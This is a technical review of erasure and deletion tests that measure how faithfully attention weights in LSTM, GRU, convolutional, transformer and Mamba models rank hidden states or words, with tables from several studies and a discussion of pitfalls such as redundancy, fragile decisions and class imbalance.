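Attention's result is easier to interpret as a position between random order and the best order than as a raw fraction. Its 0.40 is 0.26 away from random order, which is 57% of the 0.46 between random order and the best order. Zhou and Shah removed words from film-review sentences given to RoBERTa, a transformer model. They had to remove 72.3% of the words in random order, 54.5% when they ranked words by the size of each word's gradient, and 25.2% in the best order they found, using beam search. With LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, they had to remove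 28.1%. LIME therefore came close to the best order they found, covering 94% of the distance from random order, compared with 38% for the gradient.

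## Results for recurrent models trained in the ordinary way

Most of the evidence on how well attention ranks recurrent hidden states comes from Serrano and Smith's 2019 experiments, whose recurrent encoders are bidirectional GRUs. Deleting hidden states in order of attention often flipped a model's decision sooner than deleting them in random order. Deleting them in order of gradient flipped the decision sooner than attention order more often than it flipped it later. The evidence on LSTMs is more limited because Mohankumar and colleagues compare attention only with random order, and Chrysostomou and Aletras delete words instead of hidden states.

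### Serrano and Smith's 24 models

The texts come from four collections. Yahoo Answers questions fall into ten topics, IMDB film reviews have ten possible ratings, and Amazon and Yelp reviews have five. The average length ranges from 73 words for Amazon to 395 for IMDB, and the test sets contain between 13,548 and 650,000 texts.

For each collection, Serrano and Smith trained six models. Three are hierarchical, with a final attention layer that averages one state per sentence. The other three are flat, with a single attention layer over all the words in the text. Each group has one model with a GRU encoder, one with a convolutional encoder and one with none. The convolutional encoder computes each state from an item and at most two neighbours on either side. The flat model without an encoder uses its attention layer to average the plain word vectors. All 24 models use additive attention and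 a linear classifier.

The GRU models were the most accurate of their group on every collection. Leaving out the encoder lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and 6.4 percentage points, so dropping it to get more readable attention would mean accepting a less accurate model.

### Erasing a single state

The table gives the outcomes of the single-state test for the eight GRU models, as percentages of the test texts. The top state is the one with the highest attention weight.

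| Model | Texts | Only the top state flips the decision | Only the random state does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Yahoo | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| Hierarchical | IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Hierarchical | Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Hierarchical | Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |
| Flat | Yahoo | 9.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 90.3 |
| Flat | IMDB | 14.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 85.3 |
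| Flat | Amazon | 7.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 91.6 |
| Flat | Yelp | 8.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 91.4 |

When only one of the two erasures flips the decision, it is clearly more often the erasure of the top state. The gap is smallest for the hierarchical Amazon model, where erasing the random sentence caused the flip in 26% of such texts. The gap is very large in the flat models, but the comparison there also favors the top state more, because a random word among several hundred usually has a tiny weight and erasing it hardly changes the average.

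The last column is harder to reconcile with the usual reading of a heat map, because erasing the most heavily weighted state left the decision unchanged in at least 85% of texts for each of these models. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread over the text. For example, a question about sport may contain several sentences that would each be enough to identify the topic. They still found the result surprising for the hierarchical models, which typically assign weights to ten sentences or fewer.

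Results were similar for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which also registers changes too small to flip a decision. Erasing the top state nearly always changed the output probabilities more than erasing the random one. The exceptions were mostly small and mostly involved two states with nearly equal weights, as expected if the weights rank states faithfully. The hierarchical Yahoo models had more exceptions with a wide gap between the weights. But the size of the gap poorly predicted how much the effects of the two erasures differed. Even when the top state's weight exceeded the other's by 0.4, the effects were often almost the same. The difference grew noticeably only at larger gaps, when one state held most of the attention.

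Serrano and Smith repeated the single erasure with the top states of the gradient and product rankings. Averaging their percentages over the four collections gives the share of decisions that each ranking's first choice flips:

| Encoder | Structure | Attention | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Hierarchical | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| GRU | Flat | 10% | 9% | 14% |
| Convolution | Hierarchical | 14% | 18% | 21% |
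| Convolution | Flat | 11% | 15% | 26% |
| None | Hierarchical | 32% | 37% | 43% |
| None | Flat | 19% | 11% | 32% |

The product ranking's top state flipped more decisions than attention's in all 24 models. The gradient's top state flipped more decisions than attention's in 14 models and fewer in 10, according to the percentages in Serrano and Smith's tables. In their text, they mistakenly write that it flipped fewer in 14.

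Nine of those ten models are flat. The gradient ranking does not account for the size of the attention weights, so in a text of several hundred words its top-ranked state may have almost no weight in the average. Hierarchical models average over only a handful of sentences, so most states have enough weight to matter. In all four hierarchical GRU models, the gradient's top-ranked state did better than attention's.

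The product column also shows that at least 15% of decisions in the hierarchical GRU models, and 14% in the flat ones, depended on a single state. Attention's first choice changed the decision about three-quarters as often as the product ranking's. Attention did worse by this standard in the convolutional models, especially the flat ones, where its first choice changed the decision less than half as often. Recurrent encoders therefore don't seem to make attention unusually bad at picking the first state, but they leave few decisions that any single state can change.

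### Erasing states in ranked order

The full test continues erasing states until the decision flips. The attention ranking often needed fewer erasures than random order in the models with encoders, but in many cases it needed far more than the gradient or product rankings. The product ranking often needed slightly fewer erasures than the gradient ranking.

Serrano and Smith also compared attention and the gradient text by text in the 16 models with encoders, eight recurrent and eight convolutional. In 10 of the 16, the gradient ranking flipped the decision with fewer erasures than the attention ranking on more than half of all test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did.

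That margin counts against the attention ranking, because the gradient ranking ignores the size of the weights. But the attention ranking did better on some texts in every model, so the weights do carry information that the gradient lacks.

In three of the four flat GRU models, erasing the gradient's top-ranked state flipped fewer decisions than erasing attention's, yet the gradient ranking did better over the whole test. Serrano and Smith also infer that the gradient must gain its lead on texts where both rankings need several erasures. This is probably partly because the gradient ranking places states that oppose the decision last. The attention ranking places such a state early if its weight is high, and erasing it strengthens the decision and delays the flip.

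By the time of the flip, erasing states in gradient or product order had typically removed less of the original attention weight than erasing them in attention order. The difference was about 0.25 or more in most models. The rankings therefore differ on states that a heat map would visibly shade, not only on the faintest words.

The number of erasures was also high in absolute terms. In several box plots for models with encoders, the median or lower quartile of the fraction erased is at or very close to 1. Where the lower quartile is that high, about three-quarters of the texts kept their original decision until the test had removed nearly every state. Some decisions changed only when every state had been removed, leaving the zero vector, so these cases give no evidence about the order of the states.

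Serrano and Smith found the late flips most striking in the flat GRU models. The decision often flipped only after many states with small weights had been erased, even though a softmax over several hundred words usually gives a few of them large weights and the rest very small ones. Serrano and Smith add that a list of several hundred states would be of little use to a human reader, even if it were the smallest set that flips the decision. This is a fair complaint about attention as an *explanation*, but it isn't evidence of a bad ranking, since the best possible order might need just as many erasures.

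### Recurrent, convolutional and no encoder

Decisions flipped much sooner in the flat convolutional models than in either kind of GRU model. Serrano and Smith's explanation is that a bidirectional GRU can spread the signal from a few informative words over the states of many others, while their convolutions can carry it only two positions. The hierarchical GRU and convolutional models differed far less. The hierarchical convolution runs over sentences, and its five-sentence window covers an average Amazon review.

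Without an encoder, the fraction erased fell further. For the flat model on Amazon reviews, at most 12.4% of texts needed more than half of their words erased under any of the four rankings, including random order. In these models, attention generally did at least as well as the gradient, though the product ranking was still often more efficient.

Random order mostly improved as well. If even a random order flips decisions early, the decisions themselves are easier to overturn. Serrano and Smith call them more brittle, and suggest that the word vectors have to encode the decision directly when there is no encoder to combine them. So the drop in attention's fraction from a GRU to no encoder reflects both a better ranking and a more fragile decision. Comparing attention with the gradient within each model isolates the ranking. By that comparison, attention does improve when the encoder is removed,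 from worse than the gradient in every model to about level with it.

Serrano and Smith trained one model for each combination of texts, structure and encoder, so a difference between two particular models could be partly due to chance in training. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the main pattern, which was consistent across four collections of texts. They tested only additive attention and only classification, which limits how far the results extend. In a task with thousands of possible outputs, such as translation, almost any erasure might change the top choice, so they doubt that decision flips would be very informative there.

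### Plain LSTMs

Mohankumar and colleagues applied the same erasure test to LSTMs. Their model has one forward LSTM layer, with 256 numbers in each hidden state for most tasks, followed by additive attention and a linear classifier. They trained it on a wider range of tasks than Serrano and Smith used:

- classifying a single text, with two classes, including reviews, tweets, news articles and medical records
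- deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither
- deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing
- answering questions about short artificial stories (a collection called bAbI) or CNN news articles

In several of these datasets, the plain LSTM changed its decision only after the test had erased a large fraction of the hidden states in attention order. Mohankumar and colleagues conclude that states near the bottom of the attention ranking contribute significantly to the decision, which makes the ranking questionable. They attribute the problem to hidden states that are too similar to one another.

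They explain the late flips in the paraphrase task differently. Judging whether two questions mean the same thing depends on the whole sentence, so the decision survives the loss of a few states. If that is right, late flips in this task are weak evidence against attention, because even with a perfect ranking, many states would have to be removed before the decision flipped.

Question answering is the clearest case in which a plain LSTM's attention weights identify the hidden states its decision depends on. Erasing states in descending order of attention quickly flipped the model's decisions. Mohankumar and colleagues found that the model tends to attend to the answer itself, which usually appears as a word or phrase in the passage. Once the test erases the states at those words, the model can no longer produce the answer.

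However, two features of these tasks may have made quick flips easier to obtain. First, a question can have many possible answers, so more alternatives could overtake the model's top answer than in a two-class task. Second, the plain LSTM was right only 40.1% and 47.7% of the time on the two harder kinds of bAbI question, which need two or three supporting statements. A model with such low accuracy may give its top answer only slightly more probability than the next. This second concern doesn't apply to the easiest bAbI questions, which need one supporting statement, because the model's accuracy on them was 99.1%.

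The LSTM results are weaker evidence about the ranking than the GRU results. Mohankumar and colleagues include a random ranking in their plots, but they mainly compare the plain LSTM with their modified LSTMs and don't say how much attention improved on chance. They also don't include a gradient or product ranking. When hidden states are erased in attention order, a late decision flip could mean that the ranking is poor or that the evidence is spread so widely that every ranking would be slow. Serrano and Smith could distinguish these explanations for GRUs because they had a ranking that flipped decisions faster. For plain LSTMs, erasing hidden states has shown that flips often come late, but we can only infer from the GRU results that a much better order was available.

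### Deleting words instead of states

Chrysostomou and Aletras used a word-deletion test to compare attention rankings with gradient rankings in LSTMs. They trained bidirectional LSTMs and GRUs, convolutional networks, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each word separately, and the transformer BERT, each with an attention layer on top. Their five text collections include film reviews, news articles, tweets and medical records.

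The table shows the average fraction of words that had to be deleted before the unmodified models' decision flipped. The last column is an average of the separate results for integrated gradients, a method that assigns importance to the input words by adding up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one.

| Encoder | Attention | Gradient | Product | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
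| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| GRU | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Convolution | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| MLP | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The LSTM and GRU results are almost identical, which is some reassurance that Serrano and Smith's findings aren't peculiar to GRUs. In both, ranking words by attention requires deleting more than half the text, and ranking them by gradient requires deleting about a fifth less.

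The last column shows a problem specific to reading attention as a ranking of words rather than states. In the LSTM, deleting words in the order given by integrated gradients flipped decisions after a third of the words, far fewer than even the product ranking needed. The product ranking is close to the best order for erasing states, but it doesn't account for how deleting a word alters the other states. In the MLP, each state depends only on its own word, so deleting a word amounts to erasing its state, and the product ranking beat integrated gradients.

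Chrysostomou and Aletras take the lower fractions for the MLP and the convolution as a sign that attention becomes more important to a model when the encoder mixes in less context. Serrano and Smith's comparison of encoders supports this reading. But in Chrysostomou and Aletras's results, the other rankings improved more than attention did. Attention trailed the gradient by 0.12 in the LSTM and by 0.20 in the MLP, so it did worse relative to the gradient without recurrence. This conflicts with Serrano and Smith's models without encoders, where attention did about as well as the gradient. However, an MLP still transforms each word vector before the attention layer, and the two studies also used different texts and numbers of classes. The studies agree that decisions flip sooner without recurrence, but not that attention becomes the better of the available rankings.

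Deleting only the top-ranked word gives a result close to Serrano and Smith's for single states. In the LSTM, deleting the word with the most attention flipped 6.2% of decisions, compared with 8.3% for the top word in the product ranking, so attention again produced about three-quarters as many flips. In the MLP, the figures were 8.0% and 13.7%, so attention produced less than three-fifths as many. With recurrent encoders, attention is a tolerable guide to which item should rank first, though deleting the top item flips few decisions under any ranking.

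The kind of text matters at least as much as the encoder. Averaged over all five encoders, attention order needed 0.88 of the words in tweets about drug reactions, which average 22 words, but 0.28 of the words in medical records, which average 2,180. That lower fraction is still roughly 600 words in a record of average length.

The results also depend on the attention formula. Additive attention, which Serrano and Smith used, as did Mohankumar and colleagues, needed 0.44 of the words on average. Scaled dot-product attention, which scores each state by multiplying it directly with a learned vector, needed 0.60. Results for one formula may therefore make the other look better or worse than it is. Chrysostomou and Aletras's main results include no random order, so their 0.56 for the LSTM shows that attention ranks words less efficiently than the gradient, but not how it compares with chance.

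### Tests since 2024

No study since 2024 appears to have repeated the ranked erasure of hidden states in LSTMs or GRUs, or applied it to newer recurrent designs. Research on attention in LSTMs has continued, but on other questions. *Pruning Literals for Highly Efficient Explainability at Word Level* (2024) evaluates the attention maps of LSTMs by removing words from the input. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) addresses plausibility by training attention over bidirectional LSTM states to agree better with human annotations.

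Tongloy and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison similar to the original, but they ranked words in transformers and in a model that only averages word vectors. They compared rankings that were random, by attention, and by attention times gradient. Among sentence pairs whose answer could be changed by deleting a single word, deleting the word with the most attention changed the answer for as few as 45% in one model, and for 61% in another. In their standard transformer, attention times gradient gave the best ranking apart from trying every deletion. This fits the earlier pattern in recurrent models, where attention weights help but need the gradient to supplement them.

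The newer recurrent designs are mostly state-space models such as Mamba. These carry a state from one position to the next as an LSTM does, but the update is linear in the previous state, with coefficients that depend on the input. They have no separate attention layer. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) showed how to rewrite Mamba's update as a matrix of weights between positions, much like a transformer's attention. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extended the matrix to cover more of the Mamba layer and derived similar matrices for other designs, including RWKV and Griffin.

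Zimerman and colleagues tested the matrices by masking an image's pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and measuring how fast a vision model lost accuracy. They scored each ranking by the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. The extended matrix scored 13.3, against 17.3 for the earlier version and 20.7 for the attention of a comparable transformer. Another method built on the extended matrix scored 11.4. These scores show that the extended matrix describes Mamba better than the earlier one, but not how either compares with a random order. The test also masks the input, so it doesn't directly measure how well the matrices rank hidden states.

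The nearest recent counterpart is Parveen and Zia (2026), in *Certified, Not Explained*. Their Mamba-based model judges whether a nodule in a lung scan is malignant. It divides the image into 64 patches and computes a gate, a number from 0 to 1, for each. The model later averages its hidden states with weights that include this gate, so the gate has much the same job as an attention weight. Parveen and Zia replaced the patches with air in ranked order and measured how quickly the malignancy score moved, on a scale where 1 is the maximum and higher is better. The averages over 15 trained models were:

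| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.655 |
| Gate | 0.905 |
| Gradient times input | 0.927 |
| MambaLRP, which traces the score back through the network | 0.927 |
| Hidden attention | 0.937 |

The gate did better than random order and worse than hidden attention in all 15 models. As in the GRU models, it fell between chance and the rankings computed after the fact, but it trailed those rankings by a much narrower margin. It covered 89% of the distance from random order to the best ranking in the table.

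Parveen and Zia also removed the 16 top-ranked patches, a quarter of the total, and retrained a separate classifier on the rest, so that its test images resembled its training images. The probability that it rated a random malignant nodule above a random benign one was 0.874 with no patches removed, 0.827 after removing random patches, 0.721 after removing those the gate ranked highest and 0.702 after removing those hidden attention ranked highest. The last two don't differ significantly, so the gate's top quarter holds about as much information on malignancy as hidden attention's, even if the gate's order is slightly worse.

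For half of the training patients, Parveen and Zia also trained the gate on radiologists' outlines of the nodule, which is supervision that ordinary attention doesn't get. Their deletion test counts any change in the score, whether towards malignant or benign, and they note that this may favour gradient-based rankings. A good result for a supervised gate over image patches is weak evidence about the attention weights of a text model trained only on its task.

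## When the erasure test misleads

A decision can flip late even when attention ranked the hidden states well, or early when it ranked them badly. The fraction erased also depends on how evidence is spread across the text, how the classifier responds to unusual averages and how the tester counts. Most of these effects can be recognised in the results, and most are easy to remedy.

### Redundant evidence

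If any one of several states is enough to uphold a decision, the decision flips late whichever ranking a tester follows. In the extreme case, no partial erasure flips it. Suppose five states have attention weights of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.04, as in the earlier example, but now all favour "positive", with per-state scores of 0.4, 3.0, 1.0, 2.0 and 1.5. The table shows the probability of "positive" as the tester erases the states in two orders.

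| States erased | Attention order | Gradient order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

The score is always a weighted average of the remaining per-state scores, so it can't fall below the lowest of them, 0.4 (a probability of 0.60). The test therefore gives both rankings the same result, either a fraction of 1 or an exclusion, even though removing states in gradient order lowers the probability at every step and removing them in attention order never brings it below its starting point.

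If the prediction flips late under every ranking, including rankings that don't use attention, that is a sign of redundancy. The tweets about drug reactions in Chrysostomou and Aletras's word-deletion test may be an example. For their LSTM with additive attention, 80% to 82% of the words had to be deleted to flip the prediction under three methods that ignore the attention weights, so a high percentage for attention is weak evidence against attention on these tweets.

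If the classifier is linear, a tester can run it on each state alone to find exactly which texts have a decision that no partial erasure can flip. If every state alone gives the recorded decision, no partial erasure can flip it, however many classes there are. If some state gives a different class, erasing all the others flips the decision. This takes $n$ runs per text. The tester can then report the share of unflippable texts separately and compare rankings on them by probability.

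Researchers often pair removal with the opposite test, in which they keep only the top-ranked items and check whether the prediction stays the same. They usually call the removal score comprehensiveness and the keeping score sufficiency. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of explanations across languages, interprets high sufficiency with low comprehensiveness as a sign that the model could have predicted the same label from other cues.

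When the keeping test retains only one hidden state, that state receives all the attention, so its original weight has no effect on the result. In a two-class model, the gradient ranking's first choice therefore wins by construction. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such conflicts are general. Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third common measure can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They trace the disagreement to three choices, namely which altered inputs to compare, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

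Shanklin and colleagues argue that the intended use must justify these choices, though it may not settle all of them. The decision flip is a natural criterion for a reader who wants to know why a model chose one class over another, while the change in probability is more relevant to someone asking what made the model so confident.

### Fragile decisions

The opposite mistake is to credit attention with early flips that any ranking would have produced. In Serrano and Smith's models without encoders, random order also flipped decisions sooner. Here are three invented models, with the average fraction erased under each ranking:

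| Model | Random order | Attention | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Attention's fraction is three times as high in model A as in model B, but it covers half the distance from random order to the best order in A and only a quarter in B. The sign of fragility is a random fraction that falls along with attention's. Comparing models by the gap between attention and random order removes most of the error, but not all of it, because a fragile model leaves less room for a gap. In model C the gap is only 0.06, even though attention covers three-quarters of the available distance.

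Edin and colleagues make a similar correction when they rescale scores between the best and worst possible values. Finding these values is slow, so they call for faster alternatives. For hidden states and a linear classifier, sorting the states by their products quickly finds the best order. With two classes, the worst order needs no search either. Erasing states from the lowest product up never flips a positive decision while any state remains, because the average of the remaining products is always positive.

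### Averages the classifier has rarely met

Bastings and Filippova mention a known problem with erasure in general. A prediction may change because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data, rather than because an important feature is missing.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this needs a better argument. For one particular trained model, they say, replacing the features clearly caused the prediction to change. But the model's response to strange inputs depends on its random starting values and training settings, while people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. They imagine a model trained to classify single words, and a tester who replaces each word with a placeholder that never appeared in training. Every importance score then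 depends on the model's prediction for the placeholder, which it did not learn from the data.

Hase and colleagues removed random words from the inputs of two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, in several ways and measured the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they hid the words from the attention layers or replaced them with a placeholder. Replacing the words' vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than the placeholder did. They then trained new models on the ordinary texts plus copies with most of the words removed at random. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.7 points on average, but raised it on reduced texts by up to 22.9 points.

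It also lowered the best comprehensiveness score that a random search could find on BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions, from 55.8 to 31.6. Part of the original score had come from the model's erratic response to unfamiliar inputs.

Erasing hidden states is milder than removing words. The saved states all come from the real text, the rescaled weights sum to 1, and a linear classifier's score for a mixture of states is exactly the mixture of their scores. But the individual score of a state with a tiny weight may be unreliable. A state with a weight of 0.0001 and a score of −8 has almost no effect on the original prediction, and it had little effect on training if such states always get tiny weights. Yet it determines the prediction once the test has erased every state with a larger weight.

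A flip in the model's decision may be spurious if it occurs when very little of the original attention weight remains, because the model may be reacting to an unfamiliar average of hidden states. Erasing states in attention order carries the greatest risk of this because it removes weight fastest. Spurious flips would therefore come after fewer erasures in attention order than in other orders, making attention look like a better ranking than it is. This problem is thus unlikely to explain why attention did worse than the gradient ranking in Serrano and Smith's experiments. A tester can check for its effect by repeating the analysis without flips that occur when, say, less than 5% of the weight is left. Training with randomly erased states would make such averages familiar, but it would produce a different model from the one being tested.

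### Masking words and retraining

A more drastic solution is to retrain the model after each removal, so that it never has to classify inputs of an unfamiliar kind. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, applied this to bidirectional LSTMs with attention. Their procedure, Recursive ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

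1. Train the model and rank the words of every text.
2. Replace the top 10% of words with a placeholder.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Rank the words again with the new model, mask another 10%, and continue until no words are left.

If a ranking is faithful, masking its top-ranked words should damage performance more than masking the same share of random words. The new ranking in step 4 accounts for redundant words. If a review contains both "great" and "liked", a model may rely on "great" alone, and a faithful ranking will then put "liked" low. Once "great" is masked, the retrained model relies on "liked", and the new ranking can identify it. In an artificial task where four of the 16 features were informative and interchangeable, the recursive version matched the correct order, but a single ranking made at the start did not.

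This fix does not change the attention ranking in the hidden-state test, because rescaling after each erasure multiplies all the remaining weights by the same factor.

Madsen and colleagues summarise each result as a relative area between curves:

$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \left(b(x) - p(x)\right)dx}{\int_0^1 \left(b(x) - b(1)\right)dx}$$

Here $b(x)$ is performance after masking a share $x$ of the words at random, and $p(x)$ is performance after masking the same share in ranked order. A score of 0 means no better than random. A score of 100% would require performance to drop at once to its level with every word masked. For the LSTM, the scores in percent were:

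| Texts | Attention | Gradient | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records, anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Medical records, diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| IMDB film reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| bAbI, one supporting statement | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
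| bAbI, two | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI, three | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

Attention beat random masking on all eight datasets, though only barely on the anemia dataset, and scored highest on five. Madsen and colleagues conclude that attention can be faithful, contrary to much of the earlier literature.

The conflict with Serrano and Smith is smaller than it looks. The gradients in this table are taken with respect to the input words, not the attention weights, and there is no product ranking. The test also differs in measuring how well *new* models predict the *true* labels, so a drop shows that the masked words carried information about the label, whether or not the original model relied on them. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that retraining evaluates a type of model and not one trained instance. The results are therefore good evidence that attention in LSTMs tends to find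 informative words, but they don't show that it correctly ranks the states behind a given decision.

Retraining introduces another distortion. The rankings explain the true class, so the choice of which words to mask can reveal that class. If the method masks "bad" in negative reviews, any remaining "bad" is a clue that the review is positive. Madsen and colleagues argue that this can make a ranking look worse than it is, but not better.

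*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids repeated retraining by fine-tuning one model on texts with random masking. It then masks words in ranked order and checks at each step that the masked texts still resemble the training data. The test therefore runs on the same model that produced the ranking, but that model must have been trained for such a test.

The wide range in the table, from 7.6 to 77.7, is also a reason not to assume that a result from one task holds for another. In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, Won (2026) found a similar split within a single model that detects fake speech. Won removed one layer of a speech encoder at a time and compared the damage with the attention that layer received. The rank correlation was 0.62 for replayed recordings and −0.28 for synthetic speech, though with only 13 layers the negative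 figure is compatible with no relationship. The attention map was very stable under resampling, with a rank correlation of 0.99, so a reproducible map is not necessarily faithful.

### States that count against the decision

Attention weights are never negative, so they don't show whether a state supports or opposes the decision. Suppose three states have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and per-state scores of −1, 4 and 0.5. The products sum to 0.8, and the model predicts "positive". Erasing states in order of attention removes the opposing state first, which raises the score to 2.6 after the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Erasing the second state then leaves 0.5, so the prediction stays positive until no state is left. Erasing the second state first would have flipped it.

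Whether this is a failure of attention depends on the meaning of "important". Serrano and Smith concede that one could call a state important if it pushes the model strongly towards *any* class. By that definition an opposing state may deserve a high rank, but the erasure test treats that rank as an error. A measure that counts changes in both directions, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is then a fairer test.

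The violation test of Liu and colleagues shows how often the problem arises. It removes the item whose weight is largest in absolute value and counts a violation if the effect contradicts the weight's sign. Removing an item with a positive weight should make the model less confident in its original prediction, and removing one with a negative weight should make it more confident. Attention weights are never negative, so for them a violation is always a rise in confidence. The shares of violations for two of their datasets were:

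| Ranking | Yelp reviews | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Attention times the sign of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Attention times the size of the gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the sign, which clearly helps. But the size of the gradient helped about as much on Yelp and more on AG News, although size alone can't show whether an item supports or opposes the class the model chose. Perhaps the strongest evidence in a text usually supports that class, so favouring strong evidence also avoids most opposing items.

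Other scores can hide the problem. For one model that answers questions about images, Liu and colleagues found nearly the same sufficiency scores whether or not the top-ranked item had the wrong sign. They suggest that averaging scores over many items obscures an error in the top-ranked one.

If the tester rescales the weights after erasing a hidden state, a rise in confidence doesn't prove that the erased state opposed the decision. In the redundancy example, erasing the first state raised the probability of "positive" from 0.78 to 0.90, although that state also favoured "positive", but less strongly than the average of the others. In a two-class linear model, the sign of the product $\alpha_i z_i$ shows which class a state favours.

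### Texts that drop out of the count

Texts whose decision never flips can distort the average, especially when a two-class model predicts one class much more often. Suppose a model labels 900 texts "negative" and 100 "positive". In each group, half the decisions flip at a fraction of 0.40 and the other half survive until only the zero vector is left. The average then depends on which class the zero vector happens to get:

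| Treatment of the zero vector | Texts counted | Average fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as "negative", unflipped texts excluded | 550 | 0.45 |
| Classified as "positive", unflipped texts excluded | 950 | 0.68 |
| Either class, unflipped texts recorded as 1 | 1,000 | 0.70 |

The ranking and the partial erasures are identical in all three rows. The first row is probably the most common, since training on unbalanced data tends to produce biases that favour the larger class. The test then discards the texts from the larger class whose predictions are hardest to change, which makes the ranking look better than it is.

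Some tasks are also lopsided because one label reflects a lack of evidence. A model that detects reports of drug reactions may label a tweet "no reaction" because it finds no sign of one, and removing words seldom creates a sign. Such decisions will flip late or never under any ranking. This produces a large difference between the averages for the two predicted classes, so the averages are worth reporting separately.

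Retraining doesn't avoid this problem. Madsen and colleagues note that when the data is heavily biased, performance stays high even with every word masked. The denominator of their score then approaches zero, which makes the score unstable.

### Deleted words

Deleting a word changes the other hidden states and the attention weights, so the model can compensate by shifting its attention to another word with similar content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes the same difficulty in transformers, where later components partly compensate for the loss of an attention head, by an amount that varies between inputs. If the model's decision flips only after many words are deleted, this may therefore reflect compensation more than a poor ranking.

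This doesn't happen when a tester erases saved hidden states, because the only adjustment is the known rescaling. Running both tests on the same model helps separate the two claims. If attention ranks the states well but the words badly, this is probably because the encoder has moved information between positions.

### Large output spaces

Serrano and Smith doubt that decision flips are a suitable measure for tasks like translation, where a change from "big" to "large" would count as a flip. The sign of this problem is that erasing states in random order flips the decision nearly as soon as erasing them in order of attention, after only one or two states.

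One remedy is to choose an alternative output in advance, such as a word with the opposite meaning, and count the erasures needed to make it more probable than the original. Another is to erase a fixed number of hidden states and measure how much the original output's probability falls, instead of waiting for the output to change. The number erased should be the same for every ranking. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* takes this precaution when it compares different kinds of explanation.

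*Noiser* (2025), which concerns large language models, masks random parts of each token's vector in proportion to the token's importance score instead of removing whole tokens, because complete removal treats all the removed tokens alike. The result depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so the test is stricter than a claim about ranking requires.

### Changing attention and nothing else

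Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, object to the whole approach on philosophical grounds. They use James Woodward's account of causal explanation, in which a cause explains an outcome only if intervening on the cause would change the outcome. The intervention must be surgical, meaning that it changes one variable while the other relevant variables stay fixed. But attention weights depend on the layers before them, so the relevant system includes both, and experiments that manipulate attention hold only part of it fixed. Grimsley and colleagues conclude that Serrano and Smith's erasures are not surgical and that attention weights can't provide causal explanations.

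The argument is weak against erasure at the last layer, because erasure there leaves the hidden states and the classifier's parameters unchanged. The weights affect the prediction only through the context vector. They normally depend on the hidden states, but the purpose of an intervention is to override that dependence, and we can still learn how the weights affect the prediction when we set them by hand.

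A better version of the objection is that attention weights must sum to 1, so erasing some means rescaling the rest. But if the classifier has no biases, rescaling doesn't change the point at which the decision flips. If it has biases, the tester can run the test with and without rescaling and see whether the results agree.

Grimsley and colleagues also describe a system in which one variable affects another only through intermediate variables. They say this system resists surgical intervention because fixing the intermediates would block the effect. Attention would fail this requirement because it works through the context vector, but a light switch would also fail because it works through the current in a wire. A sensible requirement would be to fix the causes that act by other routes and leave the route under study free.

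Their argument is stronger against broader claims. Erasing hidden states doesn't show how the input words led to the prediction, because the test leaves out the encoder's role. Nor does it show what the model would have done if it had learned to attend to something else. Grimsley and colleagues endorse a related objection from Wiegreffe and Pinter, who opposed separating attention from the layers trained with it.

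### A checklist for running or reading an erasure test

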